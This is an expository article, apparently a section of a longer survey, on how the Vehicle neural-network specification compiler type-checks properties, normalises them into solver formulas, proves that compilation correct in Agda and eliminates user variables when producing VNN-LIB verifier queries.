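*Vehicle*, a paper by Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues for the FSCD 2025 conference, describes the resulting procedure. Some of its example specifications are more than 300 lines long, which makes it hard to find a non-linear expression or a quantifier alternation by eye. To explain an error, the compiler replaces every type in the specification with a meta-variable and type-checks it again with different rules for the built-in operations. The checker returns a derivation as before, and the compiler turns it into a message.

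The second type check seems meant to explain why a specification was rejected, rather than to decide whether to reject it. Vehicle's manual also presents the auxiliary type system as a way to find the source of a problem after a user tries to verify a non-linear or alternating property. Neither the paper nor the manual states outright that the second check runs only after normalisation has failed. Users can also run it themselves, without the trained network, by selecting the type system in Vehicle's type-checking command.

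Some evidence suggests that the compiler now accepts more specifications than the 2023 rules allow. Those rules require the condition of every `if` to be linear and free of quantifiers over infinite domains, because the result of the `if` may have a type with nowhere to store a label. For example, the `if` in `[0, 1] ! (if x * x > 1 then 0 else 1)` returns a position in a vector, and the type of positions has no linearity label. According to the FSCD paper, the compiler can handle quantifiers inside conditions, so enforcing the 2023 rules would reject specifications that Vehicle can compile.

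Re-checking with new rules is useful beyond error messages. Daggitt and colleagues say that Vehicle reuses the same type-checker in five ways. One is exporting a specification to a proof assistant, where some truth values must become logical statements and others, such as the condition of an `if`, must remain values that a program can compute. The compiler replaces all Boolean types with meta-variables, and a new set of rules determines which kind each one is. Another use is training, where the compiler must separate conditions on quantified variables from those on the network's behaviour. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, use the type-checker to translate specifications into a common intermediate language for four provers: Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra.

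Reusing the checker doesn't make the explanations easy to get right. Vehicle's changelog for version 0.11.0 lists three fixes to the non-linearity analysis. One bug made the analysis fail on specifications with type synonyms, which are user-defined names for types, such as `Input` for a vector of five reals. The other two concerned division by a linear quantity, such as 1/x. In some cases the analysis failed, and in others the message referred to a multiplication that didn't exist. The 2023 language has no division, and its derivations for N describe only the two sides of a multiplication, which may explain the incorrect message. Three bugs are little evidence of how often users met them, but they show that each feature of the language needs correct rules in the auxiliary systems as well as in the main one, because a mistake there can mislead the user about what is in the program.

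The limits that the messages have to explain are also changing. The compilation algorithm that Daggitt and colleagues published in 2024 still excludes alternating quantifiers, but it allows non-linear constraints on quantified variables if the verifier supports them. It adds a requirement that an algebraic solver be able to recover the quantified variables from the network's inputs. The label N is therefore no longer enough to reject a property, and a property can be rejected for a reason that neither linearity nor polarity captures.

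Verifiers based on abstract interpretation pose a harder problem. Instead of exact values, they track simple shapes that enclose all possible values, such as boxes or zonotopes (a kind of symmetric polytope), and they accept only specifications that fit their chosen shapes. *Developing programming language support for end-to-end verification of neural AI agents* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2025) lists as an open problem whether any type system can approximate that condition, and how to explain a rejection if none can.

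## Compiling accepted specifications and proving it correct

Once a property passes the acceptance test, the compiler has to turn it into a formula that a solver can read. In their 2023 paper, Daggitt and colleagues describe a procedure that does this using the type labels, and they prove it correct in Agda.

### Evaluating a program into a formula

Daggitt and colleagues use normalisation by evaluation to remove function calls from a specification. The compiler runs the specification much as an interpreter would, but the values it computes are pieces of the target formula. An ordinary interpreter needs a value for x to evaluate `2 * (x + 1)`. This compiler evaluates x to the linear expression x, the addition to x + 1, and the multiplication to 2x + 2. The compiler could instead replace each call with the function's body, simplify, and repeat until nothing changes, but the developer would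 then have to prove separately that this process stops and always ends in a formula.

A function in the specification becomes a function on such pieces. For example, `inRange` becomes a function that takes a linear expression and returns a formula. To evaluate `inRange 0 and inRange 1`, the compiler calls this function twice and joins the two formulas with "and". The result contains no calls because evaluation has already carried them out.

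The labels determine what kind of piece each term becomes:

| Type | Ordinary meaning | Piece of the target formula |
|---|---|---|
| `Real C` | A number | The same number |
| `Real L` | A number | A linear expression |
| `Real N` | A number | A dummy value with no content |
| `Bool l U` | True or false | Comparisons joined by "and" and "or" |
| `Bool l ∃` | A statement | A formula that may contain "there exists" |

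The labels also ensure that evaluation never gets stuck. Multiplication is the risky case. If one factor has the label C, it is an actual number by the time the compiler multiplies, so the compiler can scale the coefficients of the other factor. If both have the label L, the result has type `Real N`, and the compiler returns the dummy value and continues. The lost information doesn't matter, because any comparison that uses the product also has the label N and can't be part of a formula with the label L.

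Negation is handled similarly. The target formulas have no "not", so the compiler replaces each comparison with its opposite and swaps "and" with "or". For instance, x ≤ 3 ∧ y > 0 becomes x > 3 ∨ y ≤ 0. Negating a formula with a "there exists" would require a "for all", but the result would then be labelled ∀, not ∃.

The specification language has no recursion, so every evaluation ends. Daggitt and colleagues write the whole procedure as one Agda function, which takes a term of type `Bool L ∃` and returns a formula with all its quantifiers at the front. Agda accepts a function only if it returns a result of the declared type for every input, so the definition itself is a proof that every term of this type compiles.

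This design also limits how the procedure can handle falsely rejected specifications. In `[x * x, 0] ! 1`, both elements have type `Real N`, so the harmless 0 becomes a dummy value too. A compiler that normalises first and checks the labels only after a failure needs a different normaliser, which the 2023 proof doesn't cover.

### Conditions and network calls inside arithmetic

Two features of the language don't fit this scheme directly. The first is the `if` expression. When both branches are truth values, the compiler can rewrite `if c then a else b` as (c ∧ a) ∨ (¬c ∧ b). But the branches can also be numbers, as in `(if x > 0 then 2 * x else 0) + 1`, and no single linear expression equals that sum.

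The second is a call to the network, `f e`, whose value isn't a linear expression in the variables of e. So the compiler has to introduce a variable u for the input and a variable v for the output, and add the constraints u = e and v = f u. These constraints belong in the surrounding formula, which the compiler hasn't built yet when it reaches the call in the middle of a sum.

Daggitt and colleagues let the evaluator treat conditions and definitions as if they were allowed inside arithmetic. A numeric term now evaluates to a small tree with linear expressions at its leaves. Each node above the leaves splits on a condition, names the value of a linear expression, or names the output of f for a named input. The type of these trees, which they call Lift, is a monad, a functional programming structure that lets later steps work on a computation's results while keeping the rest of its structure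 in place. For example, adding 1 to a tree adds 1 to every leaf without changing the conditions or names. When the evaluator reaches a truth value, it can convert the conditions into "and" and "or", and the names into variables bound by "there exists".

Take this specification:

```
exists x. f (if x > 0 then 2 * x else 0) <= 3
```

The argument of f evaluates to a tree with the condition x > 0 and the leaves 2x and 0. The evaluator then applies f at each leaf, with fresh variables for the input and output:

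```
if x > 0
  then let u1 = 2x; let v1 = f u1; v1
  else let u2 = 0;  let v2 = f u2; v2
```

The comparison replaces the leaves with v1 ≤ 3 and v2 ≤ 3. These are truth values, so the evaluator can now eliminate the `if` and the definitions:

```
∃x. (x > 0 ∧ ∃u1 v1. u1 = 2x ∧ v1 = f u1 ∧ v1 ≤ 3)
  ∨ (x ≤ 0 ∧ ∃u2 v2. u2 = 0  ∧ v2 = f u2 ∧ v2 ≤ 3)
```

Finally, it moves all the quantifiers to the front. To check the result, suppose f w = 5 − w. The second case fails because f 0 = 5, but x = 1 satisfies the first case, with u1 = 2 and v1 = 3. The same x satisfies the original specification.

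Keeping v1 = f u1 separate from the arithmetic matches how the solvers work. In Marabou's input format, the network's inputs and outputs are variables, and the call to the network is implicit. General SMT solvers also handle linear arithmetic and unknown functions in separate components.

This method can produce large formulas. For example, a sum of ten numeric `if` expressions with independent conditions produces 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves. Daggitt and colleagues don't analyse this growth, because their aim was a general method that they could prove correct. Such a proof is harder than it may seem. They note that `if` expressions complicated earlier normalisation proofs for the Nested Relational Calculus, a similar language for database queries, and that one published proof contained a bug.

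### What Theorem 4.1 proves

The correctness theorem compares two meanings of a specification. The standard meaning of a term t, written S⟦t⟧, treats numbers as numbers and quantifiers as quantifiers. The normaliser produces a formula N⟦t⟧, which has a meaning of its own. Theorem 4.1 states that the two agree for every term t of type `Bool L ∃` without free variables, and for every function f:

```
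S⟦t⟧ f  ⇔  ⟦N⟦t⟧⟧ f
```

The theorem states that the specification is true exactly when the formula has a solution. Agda represents a statement as the set of its proofs, and a proof of an existential statement includes the value that makes it true. The theorem therefore also gives a way to turn a solver's model back into values for the user's variables.

A direct proof by induction on the structure of t doesn't work. The theorem is about truth values, but the parts of a specification also include numbers and functions. Daggitt and colleagues use a standard technique called logical relations, which defines for each type what it means for the two interpretations to agree:

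- A number agrees with a linear expression if the expression evaluates to that number.
- A truth value agrees with a constraint if the constraint holds exactly when the value is true.
- A statement agrees with a formula if both are true or both are false.
- Two functions agree if they turn inputs that agree into outputs that agree.

All of this is relative to an assignment of rational numbers to the variables. The assignment must be able to grow during the proof because the evaluator introduces new variables such as u1 and v1. The proof shows that each construct of the language preserves agreement. For a complete specification of type `Bool L ∃`, the theorem states exactly this agreement.

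The theorem covers only a single function from the rational numbers to the rational numbers, so it excludes even the monotonicity example, which has five inputs. It is also limited to existential queries, though Daggitt and colleagues expect universal and parallel ones to be minor extensions. The proof assumes functional extensionality, the principle that two functions are equal if they give equal results for all inputs. This assumption is common, but Agda doesn't include it by default.

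Using rationals instead of reals could matter in principle. If f x = x², then `exists x. f x == 2` is true for the reals and false for the rationals. The theorem still holds, because both its sides use rationals, but a solver for the reals would find the formula satisfiable. The difference disappears for a ReLU network with rational weights, because such a network is equivalent to a linear formula with rational coefficients, and any such formula with a real solution also has a rational one.

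The proof covers an Agda model of the compiler, while Vehicle is a Haskell program. The model starts from a specification that already has its labels, so the proof doesn't cover the algorithm that infers them. A bug in the Haskell code or in the solver could still produce a wrong answer.

Daggitt and colleagues describe the compilation as "sound and complete" but the type system as incomplete. These claims are compatible because completeness of the compilation means that every specification with acceptable labels compiles. The type system is incomplete because some specifications that a solver could handle don't get acceptable labels.

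### From formulas to verifier queries

The formulas in the theorem are still not in the form that network verifiers read. Daggitt's June 2026 talk, *Formal Verification of Neural-Cyber-Physical systems*, lists four tasks for a compiler that targets verifiers. It has to replace network calls with relations between inputs and outputs, as in v = f u, rewrite the user's variables in terms of the network's, and detect and explain non-linearity and alternation. Compilation time should grow only linearly with the size of the network's inputs and outputs.

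The 2023 normaliser does the first of these but leaves the user's variables in the formula. In the example above, x remains alongside u1 and v1. VNN-LIB, the standard file format for queries to network verifiers, doesn't allow this, because its only variables are the inputs and outputs of networks. In the latest version of their VNN-LIB paper, Daggitt and colleagues distinguish these network variables from the user variables that the specification quantifies over. The compiler has to solve for the user variables and eliminate them.

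They illustrate this with a network that has two inputs:

```
exists (a : Tensor Real [2]).
  a[0] > 0 and a[1] > 0 and f([a[0]+a[1], a[0]-a[1]]) > 0
```

The network's inputs are x0 = a0 + a1 and x1 = a0 − a1. Adding the two equations gives x0 + x1 = 2a0, and subtracting them gives x0 − x1 = 2a1. The user variables are therefore a0 = 0.5(x0 + x1) and a1 = 0.5(x0 − x1), and the compiler can substitute these into the conditions. With y as the network's output, the query becomes:

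```
0.5(x0 + x1) > 0 ∧ 0.5(x0 − x1) > 0 ∧ y > 0
```

If the verifier returns x0 = 3 and x1 = 1, the same equations give the user a0 = 2 and a1 = 1.

The most common reason for such transformations is input scaling. In the FSCD paper, Daggitt and colleagues verify a controller that keeps a car on the road in a crosswind. The specification gives sensor readings in metres, between −4 and 4, but the network takes numbers between 0 and 1. A reading s therefore enters the network as x = (s + 4)/8, so s = 8x − 4. The condition that a reading lies between −3.25 and 3.25 becomes 0.09375 ≤ x ≤ 0.90625 in the query. The compiler does this conversion, so users can write and read the specification in metres.

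Different parts of a formula can require different solutions for the same variable. In the `if` example, the first case has the equation u1 = 2x, so x = u1/2 and the condition x > 0 becomes u1/2 > 0. In the second case, x occurs only in x ≤ 0, which some x satisfies, so the condition can be dropped. This leaves two queries, `u1 > 0 ∧ v1 <= 3` and `u2 == 0 ∧ v2 <= 3`, and the specification is true if either has a solution. According to the FSCD paper, Vehicle uses Gaussian elimination for equations and Fourier–Motzkin elimination for inequalities.

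### Keeping compilation fast

Solving the equations for every element separately would be slow, because Gaussian elimination takes time proportional to the cube of the number of variables in the worst case. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, that is about 480 million steps. The algorithm in the VNN-LIB paper avoids most of this work by using whole tensors, which are arrays with any number of dimensions. For a 2 × 2 tensor, it has one variable for the tensor, one for each row and one for each element. If a user variable goes into the network unchanged, one equation between whole tensors is enough to eliminate it. The compiler works with rows or elements only when the specification treats them differently.

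A further step removes duplicate network calls. Each call initially gets its own variables, and a verifier may have to analyse a separate copy of the network for each call. In `forall x y. f x == f y and x == y`, the two calls look different but must have equal inputs wherever x == y holds. After eliminating the user variables, the compiler looks for such equalities and merges the calls. In the paper's main example, this reduces four calls to two.

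Daggitt and colleagues tested the algorithm in Vehicle. It compiled the specification of ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, into 42 queries in 0.470 seconds. For a set of representative specifications, compilation time grew linearly with the number of network inputs, from 100 to 6,000. A compiler that writes out a condition for each input can't do better than linear growth. However, a specification that mixes hundreds of elements in its equations could still need the slow elimination, so how widely the result applies depends on how typical the test specifications are.

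### What the compiler still rejects

The VNN-LIB algorithm still rejects alternating quantifiers. This also limits the use of quantifiers inside the condition of an `if`, which the later compiler allows. Consider, for instance:

```
(if (exists z. f z >= 2) then f y else f (2 * y)) <= 3
```

As Daggitt and colleagues describe, the compiler moves such an `if` outward, so that each branch becomes a separate comparison. But the second branch applies only if the condition is false, that is, if `forall z. f z < 2`. If y is a quantified variable, an existential and a universal quantifier then both lie inside the quantifier over y, and the algorithm's rules exclude the property. A quantified condition is safe when the `if` is outside all other quantifiers, because the compiler can then split the property into separate queries.

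The algorithm can compile non-linear conditions such as `a[0] * a[0] > 2`, but few verifiers accept them. Marabou supports only linear constraints, and Daggitt and colleagues report in their 2026 paper on proof assistants that existing non-linear solvers aren't yet compatible with VNN-LIB 2.0. Most users therefore still can't verify specifications that contain non-linear conditions.

The algorithm also rejects a specification if it can't recover a user variable from the network's inputs. Suppose a specification quantifies over a number a and passes `a * a` to the network as the input x. The compiler then has to solve x = a² for a. A solver for linear equations can't do this, but one for quadratic equations returns the two solutions √x and −√x. Whether a specification compiles therefore depends on the compiler's algebraic solver as well as on the verifier.

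### Later claims of soundness

Theorem 4.1 doesn't cover the elimination of user variables. Daggitt and colleagues only sketch a soundness proof for the VNN-LIB algorithm and leave a full formal proof to future work. The sketch assumes that the algebraic solver is sound, and they claim that the algorithm is then sound for any type of number, including floating-point numbers.

This assumption is strong for floating-point arithmetic, which rounds results. If a0 = 1 and a1 = 2⁻⁶⁰ in the two-input example, then a0 + a1 and a0 − a1 both round to 1 in standard double precision, so the network receives x0 = x1 = 1. The formula a1 = 0.5(x0 − x1) then gives 0, but the query requires a1 > 0, so it excludes this input. If the network's output is positive only for that input, the specification is true but the query has no solution. A solver that is sound for floating-point numbers would have to avoid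 this ordinary algebraic step. An earlier version of the same paper stated that soundness depended on using real numbers, and the FSCD paper still describes Vehicle's semantics as assuming them.

In the FSCD paper, Daggitt and colleagues claim more broadly that they have proved the compilation sound for both training and verification, and that the training objective and the verifier queries are logically equivalent "in some general sense". They report formalising these proofs in Agda, but not the correctness of the export to proof assistants. The paper describes verification as normalisation interleaved with the elimination of user variables, and the VNN-LIB paper leaves the full proof of that elimination to future work. The two papers are consistent if the Agda proofs cover a core language and its translation into logical formulas, but not the elimination algorithm. This reading is plausible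 because the FSCD paper refers to the same Agda repository as the 2023 paper, but the FSCD paper doesn't state the scope of the proofs.

In the 2026 paper, Daggitt and colleagues add a soundness theorem for the export to proof assistants. Their short pen-and-paper proof assumes that the type-checker, the constraint solvers and the pass that specialises polymorphic functions are correct. They state that anyone who uses a verification result in a proof assistant has to trust the Vehicle compiler. They consider the risk of a mismatch in meaning low, because Vehicle's language is small and the compiler simplifies each specification before exporting it.
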